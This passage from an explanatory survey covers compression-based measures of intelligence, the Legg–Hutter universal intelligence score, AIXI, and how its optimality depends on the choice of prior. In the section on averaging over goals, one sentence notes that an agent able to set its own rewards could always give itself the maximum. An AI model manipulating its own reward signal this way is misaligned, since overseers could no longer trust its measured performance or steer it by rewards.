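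CompressARC's description of a puzzle isn't short once the network's weights are counted. Liao and Gu leave them out, although they are different for every puzzle. Even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits, while a puzzle with four pairs of the largest grids takes about 24,000 bits to write out in full. Liao and Gu call the omission "somewhat reckless" and think that fixing it might improve the results. They also found it useful to count errors in the known grids more heavily than the random numbers, so the system doesn't minimise a plain total of bits. The experiment shows that optimising an objective modelled on description length can find rules from very few examples, but it doesn't show whether the shortest complete program would give the right answers.

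The network's design also contains knowledge about the puzzles. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to decide which operations to build in, and made the network treat rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of a puzzle alike. CompressARC can crop shapes and join dots with lines, but it can't count or repeat an operation many times.

### Systems with tools

*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends code length to language models used together with search engines, calculators and programs that check their output. A sender and a receiver share the system and a description of the task. The sender transmits whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct a particular object, and only this message counts towards the code length. The value of a tool is the average number of bits by which it shortens the message.

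| Task | What the system gains | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text with each line reversed | A tool that reverses lines | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 per byte |
| Chess games | A list of legal moves | 9.828 per move | 6.545 per move |
| Proteins with parts hidden | A similar protein as a template | 200.65 per protein | 116.80 per protein |
| Answers to factual questions | The relevant documents | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer |

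This measure can detect progress on tasks that a system almost never completes. If a tool raises the chance of success from 2^–100 to 2^–10, a benchmark will show zero both times, but the message becomes 90 bits shorter. The measure can also show when information does harm. Irrelevant documents shortened the encoded answer by 3 bits on average, but lengthened it for 24 of the 100 questions.

When many different outputs would be acceptable, Qin and Zhang let the sender try numbered random seeds until the system produces one of them. The sender transmits that seed's number, and the receiver runs the system with the same seed. With 32 seeds to choose from, this takes 5 bits, plus 1 bit to indicate the method. If no seed works, the sender has to encode the original exactly.

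This measure was used to test a system that generates proteins and gets feedback from a checking program. Feedback raised the success rate from 68 to 98 per cent and cut the average message from 403 bits to 28. Nearly all of this reduction comes from having fewer failures. A success takes about 6 bits, so each failure must take more than 1,000. The 375-bit reduction therefore reflects the number of bits needed to write out a protein in full as much as the value of the feedback.

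The length of the message also depends on computing time. In another experiment, the sender compressed short stories into summaries from which the receiver could generate an acceptable version of each story. Messages averaged 292 bits when the sender tried one summary per story, 175 when it tried eight, and 128 when it tried 64.

Qin and Zhang describe their experiments as small and exploratory, and they don't retest the linear relation that Huang and colleagues found. Unlike the Hutter Prize, they don't count the size of anything the receiver already has, so a system whose document library contained all the answers would need very short messages. The line-reversing tool saves more than 2 bits per byte, although any programmer could write it in a minute, because it removes an obstacle the experimenters introduced. The measure is useful for working out which part of a system helps with a given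 task. Its drawback as a measure of intelligence is that one can improve the score by moving the difficult part into the tools.

### Whether compression needs understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) examines this idea and considers the objection that a zip program compresses a novel, yet nobody thinks it understands the plot.

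Queloz and Beckmann reply that a zip program does have expectations, though shallow ones. It exploits repeated strings and frequent symbols, and Delétang and colleagues showed that an ordinary compressor can generate new data, although the results are noisy. Queloz and Beckmann compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler replaced the records with three laws of planetary motion, which predict where Venus will be next month. A stenographer could also have shortened them by abbreviating Brahe's most common words, but that version would predict only how the next page of notes will look.

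So they reject the claim that compression is the same as understanding. In their view, understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts are related. Such a model makes good predictions, which make compression possible. This answers the objection, but it makes understanding harder to measure by file size, because one can't tell from the file whether a saving came from facts about planets or from habits of notation. Finding out requires testing the system on new cases.

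*AGI as Second Being* (Wang and Ji, 2025) raises a related problem. If intelligence is only performance, a big enough lookup table would count as intelligent. The Hutter Prize's rule helps here because it counts the size of the program, and a table that lists every answer is as long as the answers. A measure that ignores the system's size can't exclude the table this way.

Counting only the size of the theory would also be a mistake. Queloz and Beckmann mention that logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both". This makes the list of basic symbols as short as possible, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and everyday arguments become very long. The discovery is still a real advance for someone who studies logic itself, so which set of basic symbols is better depends on what one wants to describe with it.

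### Noise and shortcuts

A lossless compressor has to encode details that nobody cares about. For a photograph of a million pixels, specifying which of 1,000 animals it shows takes about 10 bits. A slightly better model of the camera's sensor, saving a hundredth of a bit per pixel, saves 10,000 bits. An objective that counts bits will therefore favour improving the sensor model, even if the user only wants to know whether the animal is a cat.

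Pure noise doesn't change the ranking, because no compressor can shorten it and so it adds the same amount to every total. Queloz and Beckmann treat it as part of what a model can't explain. But a lot of unimportant detail is predictable, and a system can improve its score by learning it.

Qin and Zhang's method is another way to avoid encoding irrelevant detail, because the receiver only has to produce something that matches the original in chosen respects. In their story experiment, a language model judged whether a reconstruction was close enough. Messages were short when the reconstruction only had to have the same characters, and became longer as it also had to have the same conflict, events and ending. Somebody must first decide which details are relevant, so code length measures performance relative to that decision.

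Compression can also reward rules that are short but unreliable. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, accept that compression "can generate compact fictions", and ask why brains and neural networks nevertheless tend to find regularities that hold up in new conditions. They answer that a shortcut requires extra bits each time it fails, which they call an "exception tax".

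Suppose a rule for recognising cows by the grass around them takes 100 bits to state, and a rule that uses their shape takes 1,100. On photographs of farms they work equally well, so the grass rule gives the shorter total. If the grass rule needs 20 extra bits for each photograph of a cow on a beach, the totals are equal after 50 such photographs, and the shape rule's total is shorter after that. Dittrich and Kinne predict a crossover of this kind whenever conditions keep changing and resources are limited. They present this as a theory to test, and say it would need revising if efficient compressors turned out to be no more robust in new conditions.

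Exceptions to a rule lengthen the code only if they are in the data. On a collection with no beaches, the grass rule is the better compressor, and its lower code length doesn't show that it will fail elsewhere. Queloz and Beckmann make the same distinction when they say that the goal is to compress future data but a learner can only practise on past data. This is a good reason to test on new text, as in the proposed contest on future Wikipedia edits, rather than on a file that hasn't changed since 2006.

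### New concepts

Wang and Ji also argue that compression cannot account for the biggest advances in science. A compressor needs categories to work with, such as objects, properties and causes, and they ask where these come from. In their view, Newton's laws and Einstein's relativity introduced new structures rather than just compressing existing data better. They think large language models only recombine the data they were given, and so cannot introduce new structures.

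Queloz and Beckmann's account of astronomy suggests that a conceptual change does improve compression, but that the improvement may only be visible across a wider range of data than the old theory was meant to explain. Kepler's laws describe the planets briefly but don't help with tides or falling objects. Newton's laws cover all of these, so they give a shorter total description once the data include more than planets.

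This explains how to compare the two theories once someone has thought of both, but not how anyone thinks of the second. The question doesn't arise for Solomonoff's predictor, because its list of hypotheses already contains every program, including any that would express Newton's laws. Systems that people can run search a much smaller space, which someone has to choose. CompressARC's designers believe that its abilities come from particular layers they built into the network, and more training on a counting puzzle doesn't teach it to count. For a system like that, Wang and Ji are right that finding a better description within a fixed set of concepts is different from finding new concepts.

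## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score

Legg and Hutter criticise compression tests on the grounds that a young child knows a lot about how to deal with the world, but little of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia. They write that succeeding in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". Their own measure scores systems that act, by averaging the rewards they earn over all computable environments.

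### From the definition to the formula

Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) reports that experts have reached no consensus, but that their definitions share several features. Most experts describe an individual who interacts with an outside world and tries to succeed at something. They also stress learning, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know that world in advance. Legg and Hutter combine these features by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

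To turn this into mathematics, Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell any agent what its goal is. Animal trainers have the same problem, because nobody can explain a trick to a dog, and they solve it with treats. The reward signal does the same job in the formal version. The score of an agent with policy π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^–K(μ) V(π, μ),

summed over every computable environment μ whose total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and as in Solomonoff's prior, each extra bit halves the weight.

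The limit on total reward replaces the discount factor. Without either, an agent that earned 0.9 in every cycle forever would have an infinite total, and so would an agent that earned 1. A discount factor solves this but also fixes how far ahead an agent should look. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition without an adjustable time horizon, so they let each environment determine when to give rewards. One environment might give 1/2 for the first correct answer, 1/4 for the second and so on, while another gives only a single reward of 1 at checkmate. They answer the complaint that the real universe has no such limit by saying that rewards are an interpretation of events, and that whoever interprets them can shrink later rewards to keep the total finite.

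Legg and Hutter require the environments to be computable because otherwise no computer could run the test, and because most incomputable environments would have little structure for an agent to learn. The agent itself need not be computable, because the definition refers only to its actions. The scale can therefore include AIXI, which is incomputable and has the highest possible score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight if the total is to stay finite. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they consider Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, to be part of intelligence. An IQ test might include the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected next number is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ – 20k³ + 70k² – 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. If simple environments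 count for more, agents that prefer simple hypotheses will do better on average.

More intelligent players will not do better every time. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points to a series of $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" each time. Anyone who says yes gets the note, so after a dozen rounds an intelligent player will keep saying yes. In the thirteenth round, the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive by luck. The score normally gives more weight to a game where yes always wins the note than to this one, because a program needs extra bits to specify the exception in round thirteen.

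### Two agents and two machines

Suppose that agent A earns 1 in one environment, agent B earns 1 in a second, and each earns 0 in every other environment. If the first environment has a complexity of 2 bits and the second has a complexity of 5 bits, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so A scores 0.25 and B scores about 0.03. On a reference machine that swaps the two complexities, the agents' scores are swapped too. The table adds an agent C, which earns half of the available reward in each environment.

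| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Score with complexities 2 and 5 | Score with complexities 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Neither agent behaves differently on the second machine. The invariance theorem limits how much a change of machine can alter each weight, but here a factor of 8 is enough to reverse the ranking. For this reason, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) makes the choice of prior an explicit part of the score.

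Legg and Hutter accept that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine. They expect the effect to be small for agents that can deal with many environments, as long as the machines being compared are simple. Agent C shows why this is plausible, since it scores the same on both machines. But C comes second on each, so a steady score doesn't guarantee a high rank. There is also no agreed way to decide which machines are simple enough to use. Legg and Hutter mention attempts to identify the simplest universal machine, and say that nobody has found an elegant solution.

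They also use the formula to rank some very simple agents, starting with one that acts at random. A higher-ranked agent keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation, and usually takes that action. This agent fails in an environment that rewards only alternating between two buttons, because it doesn't remember its last action. An agent that remembers its last two actions, rewards and observations can learn to alternate.

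Even that agent does badly on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward in each cycle, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns 16 times as much as resting. Alternating between climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much in total as resting, but the agent rests because it considers only the next reward. It would climb if it added up the next two.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below the agent with the simple table. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, even perfect chess would add at most 2^–1000 to its score, and it can't learn which of two buttons to press. Legg and Hutter didn't calculate these scores, and nobody can do so exactly, because K is incomputable. Instead, they rank one agent above another by arguing that it can exploit every regularity the other can, and more. They concede that this is usually difficult for more complex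 agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, so researchers have looked for approximations.

### Averaging over goals

Every environment has its own reward, so the sum covers every goal that a program can express. One environment might reward winning at chess, and another, with the same board and rules, might reward losing. The score gives more weight to simpler goals but doesn't otherwise favour any goal. A reward for pressing the left button takes a few bits to specify, while a reward for writing a good novel would need a program that can judge novels.

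*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) makes this clearer by allowing negative rewards. It pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which rewards become punishments of the same size and vice versa. It then modifies the reference machine so that every program must begin with a keyword that determines whether the rewards are reversed. An environment and its mirror image now have programs of the same length, and therefore the same weight.

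An agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0, however skilfully it pursues some goal of its own, because its results in each environment and its mirror image cancel out. For example, a chess program that always plays to win might earn 1 for winning in the ordinary environment, but it would then earn –1 in the mirror image. An agent that treats punishments as rewards gets the negative of the score it would otherwise have had. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* similarly concludes that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a very low score is as hard to achieve as a very high one. An agent that reliably earns as little as possible must understand its environment as well as one that earns the maximum.

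Legg and Hutter point out that an agent that could set its own rewards would invalidate the measure, because it could always give itself the maximum. They compare this to taking drugs.

### Objections to the weights

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that simple environments dominate the score. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in environments of 100 bits or less. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) also criticises the score for giving the simplest problems very high weight, and for using this distribution of weights in place of a measure of difficulty.

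Some concentration is unavoidable, because if infinitely many environments have weights with a finite total, a finite number of them must hold nearly all of it. It is less clear that the cut-off comes at 100 bits. A single environment of 101 bits has a negligible weight, but there may be a vast number of them, and their combined weight depends on the machine.

Legg and Hutter deliberately weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. They describe an environment with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so it is complex but trivial to do well in. They still want to weight it by complexity, because Occam's razor is about how simple a hypothesis is, and an agent forms hypotheses about the whole environment before it knows which parts affect its reward. This weighting is consistent with their aim of rewarding the use of Occam's razor, but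 it doesn't make the score a good test of whether an agent can solve hard problems, because almost every agent may do equally well in a heavily weighted environment.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025), economists who study how to make decisions with incomplete data, question the use of Occam's razor itself. They welcome relating intelligence to performance in many environments, but know of no "serious foundation" for believing that simpler environments are more likely than complex ones. They find simplicity a vague notion that people interpret in very different ways, and point out that the universe contains both simple particles and the planets, plants and societies made from them. Statistical learning theory does justify preferring simple hypotheses, but that justification, like Grünwald's defence of MDL, doesn't assume that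 the truth is simple.

The charge of vagueness is the weaker part of this criticism. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once the machine is fixed, although people could disagree about the machine just as they disagree about simplicity. Legg and Hutter's main defence against the stronger charge, that the weights lack a foundation, is that people generally consider Occam's razor rational and that IQ tests reward it. This supports treating Occam's razor as part of what people mean by intelligence, but it isn't evidence about which environments an agent will meet.

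In decision theory, the score is one of several criteria. It averages performance over possible states of the world, using one particular set of probabilities. Dominitz and Manski describe two criteria that need no probabilities. Maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each state, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the two-environment example, A and B have a worst case of 0 and a largest shortfall of 1, while C has 0.5 for both. C is therefore the best option under both criteria, although the Legg–Hutter score never ranks it first. Decision theory doesn't determine which criterion is more intelligent.

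However, neither alternative works on Legg and Hutter's full list of environments. Some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent has a worst case of 0. Others give a reward of 1 only to an agent whose first moves enter a particular password. For any agent, there is a password of n binary moves that it has at most a 2^–n chance of entering, so every agent has shortfalls arbitrarily close to 1. To compare agents, one has to weight the environments or shorten the list. Dominitz and Manski prefer to shorten it, and regard intelligence as the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities. They admit that the vagueness then lies in the word "realistic".

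Legg and Hutter also answer an objection based on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, all methods perform equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. Some critics have concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights are unequal. The reply is correct, but it means that the ranking depends on the weights. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the weights as a separate choice and defines an intelligence measure for every set of non-negative weights, with the Legg–Hutter score as the standard example.

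### Computing cost

The score doesn't depend on how much computing an agent does. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits for as long as the agent needs. An agent that takes a century over each move has the same score as one that makes the same moves but takes a second over each.

The measure doesn't limit the time or computing power an agent can use, and many researchers would count this against it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter reply that adding such limits to the definition would be either unnecessary or wrong. If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, adding them is unnecessary because every real agent already faces them. And if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.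 They also argue that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't seem more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They regard intelligence per unit of computing as an important but separate quantity.

The example of the rat is persuasive if the question is what an agent can do. The argument about unavoidable limits is weaker, because a real environment keeps changing while an agent computes. A driver who needs an hour to recognise a red light can't drive, but the formal definition wouldn't lower their score for the delay. The score does reward learning from few observations, since an agent that needs many cycles to discover which actions bring reward will miss the early rewards.

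Because the score ignores the computing resources an agent uses, a gigantic table of precomputed answers could also get a very high score. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying they don't care whether an agent is efficient or absurdly wasteful as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. The Hutter Prize, by contrast, would penalise such a table for its size. For practical tests, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure such as Levin complexity, which includes running time. This would change which environments count as simple, but it still wouldn't penalise the agent for its own computing.

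### The tasks people care about

Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a person would score. People should manage in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they speculated that people may not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms. A critic could take this as a reason to doubt the measure, since most people would think the test was flawed if a fairly basic program outscored a person who can run a hospital.

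One response is to change the reference machine. Alexander and Hutter suggest that its influence on the score could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. If chess-related environments were the easiest to program on the machine, the formula would measure chess intelligence. Legg has moved towards a human standard. In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he called the reference machine an unresolved free parameter. He thought the most natural reference point was human intelligence in a human-like environment, and that one could imagine choosing a machine that emphasises such environments.

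This would bring the score closer to tasks that matter to people, but Legg and Hutter could no longer describe it as "in no way anthropocentric", as they did in their 2007 paper. Somebody would also have to decide which human tasks to include. In the same interview, Legg proposed a more practical test of whether a machine has reached human level, which doesn't require program lengths. The machine would first have to pass a very broad set of tests of what people can typically do. People would then look for tasks at which it fails and humans succeed, and it would count as human-level if they couldn't find any.

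### A scale for AGI and superintelligence

Legg, Hutter and other Google DeepMind researchers returned to the score in June 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the scale for three levels of machine intelligence.

- AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.
- ASI, or artificial superintelligence, outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every area of human interest. To make this concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time.
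- Universal AI is AIXI, which has the maximum score by definition. Real systems can only approach it.

Genewein and colleagues use the score to argue that machine intelligence is a continuum that extends far beyond the human level. They don't think they need exact thresholds as long as AGI and ASI scores differ greatly. They don't calculate a score for any system, and they describe their use of it as "not literal". They define their first two levels by comparison with people, and only the third depends on the formula. If people score poorly across all computable environments, as Legg and Hutter thought possible, a system could score far above humans without being able to do most human jobs.

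Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for systems that are useful in this one. They suggest restricting the tasks to those of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI, so they also mention making such tasks more probable without excluding the rest, for example by changing the reference machine. Theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but Genewein and colleagues think it may matter in practice.

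They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, so a fair comparison is with the model's architecture and training method, or between the trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A more specialised algorithm may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI is only guaranteed to overtake it eventually, as the set of tasks becomes broader.

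The scale is smooth only in theory. With ideal algorithms, more computing would steadily raise the score, but the brute-force versions would need very rapid growth in computing for each equal improvement. Real systems also have uneven abilities, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks. Two systems with the same score could therefore be good at very different things, so someone choosing between them for a particular job would need the separate results behind the score.

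## AIXI and the dependence of its optimality on the prior

Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 and defined it as the agent that maximises expected reward under the same weighting of environments as the Legg–Hutter score, so it has the highest possible score. He also proved that AIXI was optimal in ways that seemed to depend less on the weighting. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter later concluded that no remaining optimality result for AIXI was both non-trivial and independent of the reference machine.

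### The decision rule

AIXI begins with a list of all computable environments and gives each environment ν a weight of 2^–K(ν). The weighted sum is a single blended environment, ξ:

ξ(e1 … em | a1 … am) = Σ 2^–K(ν) ν(e1 … em | a1 … am).

Here a1, a2, ... are the agent's actions, and e1, e2, ... are the percepts that follow them, each consisting of an observation and a reward. After every percept, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then rescales the weights. Solomonoff's predictor updates the weights of its programs in the same way.

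To choose an action, AIXI works backwards from the last cycle it cares about, m. For every history that could lead up to that cycle, it finds the final action with the highest expected reward. It then steps back one cycle, averages over the percepts that might arrive there, and finds the best action given those averages. It repeats this until it reaches the present. The next action is therefore the a_t that achieves

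max over a_t, Σ over e_t, … max over a_m, Σ over e_m, of (r_t + … + r_m) ξ(e1 … em | a1 … am).

A version with a discount factor doesn't need a last cycle.

Suppose a device has two buttons and there are only two possible environments. In both, the left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives 0 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other, whose program is one bit longer. The prior weights are therefore 2/3 and 1/3. The table shows AIXI's expected total reward over three rounds for each first press.

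| First press | Reward | Probability | Best later presses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 1 | left, left | 1.5 |
| Right | 0 | 2/3 | left, left | 1.0 |
| Right | 1 | 1/3 | right, right | 3.0 |

Pressing right first gives an expected total reward of 2/3 × 1.0 + 1/3 × 3.0 = 1.67, so AIXI presses right. With only one round left, it would press left, because right gives an average reward of 0.33 and there would be no later round in which to use the information. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI solves the problem of when to explore "automatically, or rather, implicitly", since it values information exactly as much as it expects to gain from using it.

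If the simpler environment is the true one, AIXI earns a total of 1.0 in this game, while an agent that always pressed left would earn 1.5. AIXI is still optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, though other agents can earn more in particular environments.

### The dogmatic prior

Now suppose that, on a different reference machine, the shortest program describes a third environment. Left pays 0.5 there too, but pressing right even once ends all reward. This environment has half the weight, and the other two have 1/3 and 1/6. Over three rounds, pressing right first is now worth only 0.83, so AIXI presses left and receives 0.5. All three environments pay 0.5 for left, so their weights stay the same, and AIXI faces the same choice in the next round. It will press left forever, however far ahead it looks. If right actually pays 1, AIXI never finds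 this out and earns half what it could.

Leike and Hutter prove that some reference machine has this effect for any computable policy π. They construct an environment that behaves exactly like the blend ξ while the agent acts as π would, and pays nothing after the first departure. They call this punishment hell. The new prior, which they call dogmatic, is

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ,

where ν is the environment with the punishment and ε is a small number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so ξ′ is as much a universal prior as ξ is.

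With ε = 0.01, ν has 99 per cent of the weight. On a scale where the maximum total reward is 1, departing from π then has an expected value below 0.01, even if ξ assigns the maximum reward to the departure. AIXI therefore does what π would do as long as ξ gives π an expected value above 0.01. Nothing AIXI observes while following π will reduce the weight of ν, because ν and ξ make identical predictions for an agent that follows π.

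Suppose a task pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit and π gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while a coin toss would get half. The threat of hell does not affect AIXI if it cares only about the next reward, because hell would come only later. Leike and Hutter mention another exception. On the class of environments in which no action has permanent consequences, a Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally, provided that it looks further and further ahead over time.

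### Why the invariance theorem doesn't protect actions

Program lengths on the dogmatic machine can be close to those on the original. Leike and Hutter calculate that a compiler for running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes only about log2 (1/ε) bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. By the invariance theorem, no string is then more than about 7 bits more complex on the dogmatic machine. A forecaster who switched to it would lose at most about 7 extra bits in total, however long the sequence, but an agent who switched might act differently forever.

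A forecaster receives the next symbol whatever it predicted, so a hypothesis that keeps predicting badly keeps losing weight. But AIXI's actions affect which data it receives. It learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, and Hutter proved that its estimate of its own future reward converges to the true value. Its beliefs can stay wrong only about actions it doesn't take.

### What happens to the score

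A policy's Legg–Hutter score is its expected reward in the blend ξ. A different prior can make AIXI score almost as badly as possible. Some computable policy scores close to the minimum, because a table can store the first thousand or million actions of an agent that minimises reward, and discounting makes later actions unimportant. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for that policy will copy it.

AIXI can also score badly if it stays the same but the prior used to calculate the score changes. In one possible environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. A universal prior can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Similarly, for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a universal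 prior under which it scores almost as highly as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is subjective, and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of universal Turing machine.

The definition of Pareto optimality doesn't mention a prior. An agent is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this condition, but if the class of environments contains all computable ones, so does every other policy, even one that always takes the same action. Suppose that a rival does better than a policy π in some environment. The two must then choose different actions after some shared history. Another environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π takes and 0 forever if it isn't. The rival does worse than π there. This environment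 is computable even if π is not, because it has to store only one history and one action.

### The search for a natural machine

One reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, and hope that the examples will help in the search for natural ones. The reply is strongest against another of their machines, which makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. Every program on this machine begins with a key of m bits, which the machine uses to flip the agent's first m actions before the environment receives them. All keys have equal weight, so on average the agent's choices make no difference to the first m rewards. If AIXI's lifetime is m cycles, it has no reason to prefer one action to another. This machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, which is a good reason to reject it.

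A rule that excludes the dogmatic machine is harder to find. One could require short compilers in both directions between a candidate and some standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard. Both compilers can also be short if π is a simple policy, such as always pressing left. In 2010 Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by imagining a random walk in which universal machines simulate one another, and looking for the machines that would come up most often in the long run. He found that the walk has no stable set of long-run probabilities.

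Genewein and colleagues defend AIXI's prior on different grounds, arguing that Bayesian updating and the universal prior aren't arbitrary because both follow from first principles. This is a good argument for using some universal prior rather than, say, a short list of favourite hypotheses. But it doesn't favour one universal prior over another, and the dogmatic prior is also universal. Their claim that AIXI handles exploration implicitly is also true only relative to the prior. In the button example, AIXI weighed the value of information correctly on both machines, but on the second it concluded that it should never look.

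### Agents that keep exploring

Another reply is to change the agent. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies Thompson sampling, a method of exploration dating from 1933, to any countable list of environments. The agent draws one environment at random, according to the current weights on the environments, and acts as if it were the true one. It does this for one effective horizon, a period long enough to cover most of the weight on future rewards, and then draws again. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, 59 cycles cover 95 per cent of the weight on future rewards.

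With the dogmatic weights in the button example, the agent has a 1 in 6 chance at each draw of picking the environment in which pressing right gives a reward of 1, and it then presses right. The chance that it hasn't done so after 20 draws is under 3 per cent. The agent therefore eventually tests a dogmatic belief, whatever the reference machine.

Guarantees of this kind concern the agent's shortfall, which is the difference between its expected future reward and the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve from the same point. The table lists three versions.

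| Guarantee | What happens to the shortfall | Who achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Its average over time goes to zero | BayesExp, but not AIXI |
| In mean | Its expected size goes to zero | Thompson sampling |
| Strong, with tolerance ε | It eventually stays within ε, with probability 1 | AIQI, but not AIXI if ε is below 1/4 |

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, adds periods of deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, which doesn't model the environment. AIQI uses its history to predict how much reward will follow each action, takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires it to act at random no more than about once in 2,000 cycles. It needs some randomness because no deterministic agent can achieve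 the strong guarantee with a tolerance below 1/4.

None of these guarantees limits how long the agent will take. They also don't count reward it has already lost. If pressing right ends all rewards, the Thompson agent will eventually press right, and from then on every action earns zero, so its shortfall is zero. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent with such a guarantee has to explore all the traps in its environment, since any of them might contain "hidden treasure". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that traps also rule out any general limit on how fast losses accumulate. Thompson sampling's average loss per cycle does go to zero if the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting meets some mild conditions.

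Exploring can lose a lot of reward even without traps. Leike and colleagues describe a row of levers in which the first gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown lever among the other n gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With n = 100 and a reward of 0.999 from the first lever, a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward stays with that lever and loses 0.1 over 100 pulls, compared with always pulling the best lever. The Thompson agent tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. The Bayesian agent's choice not to explore is sensible here because its prior is accurate.

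The guarantee also does little to constrain early behaviour. A designer can include the blend ξ in the list of environments and give it nearly all the weight. The Thompson agent will then usually draw ξ and act as AIXI would, with a Legg–Hutter score almost as high as AIXI's. So exploration removes the influence of the prior only in the long run, and a designer who cares about the first thousand cycles still has to choose a good prior.

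### Versions that can run

No program can run AIXI, because it would have to evaluate every computable environment. Hutter's AIXItl is computable because it considers only policies within a length limit l and a time limit t per cycle, but the search is still far too slow to use. MC-AIXI, by Veness and colleagues, replaces the list of all programs with models that predict from a limited number of recent symbols, and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned to play a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

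Other designs reduce the planning. Self-AIXI learns to predict both its own behaviour and its environment, and chooses the action with the highest predicted value, looking only one step ahead. Kim and Lee report that the original proof of Self-AIXI's long-run optimality relied on unjustified assumptions, and they prove a version of the result for a Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random. Genewein and colleagues take such designs as a sign that AIXI could rely mostly on its predictor. They suggest that pretraining a large model to reduce log loss approximates universal prediction, and that explicit planning could be added, though they say their argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

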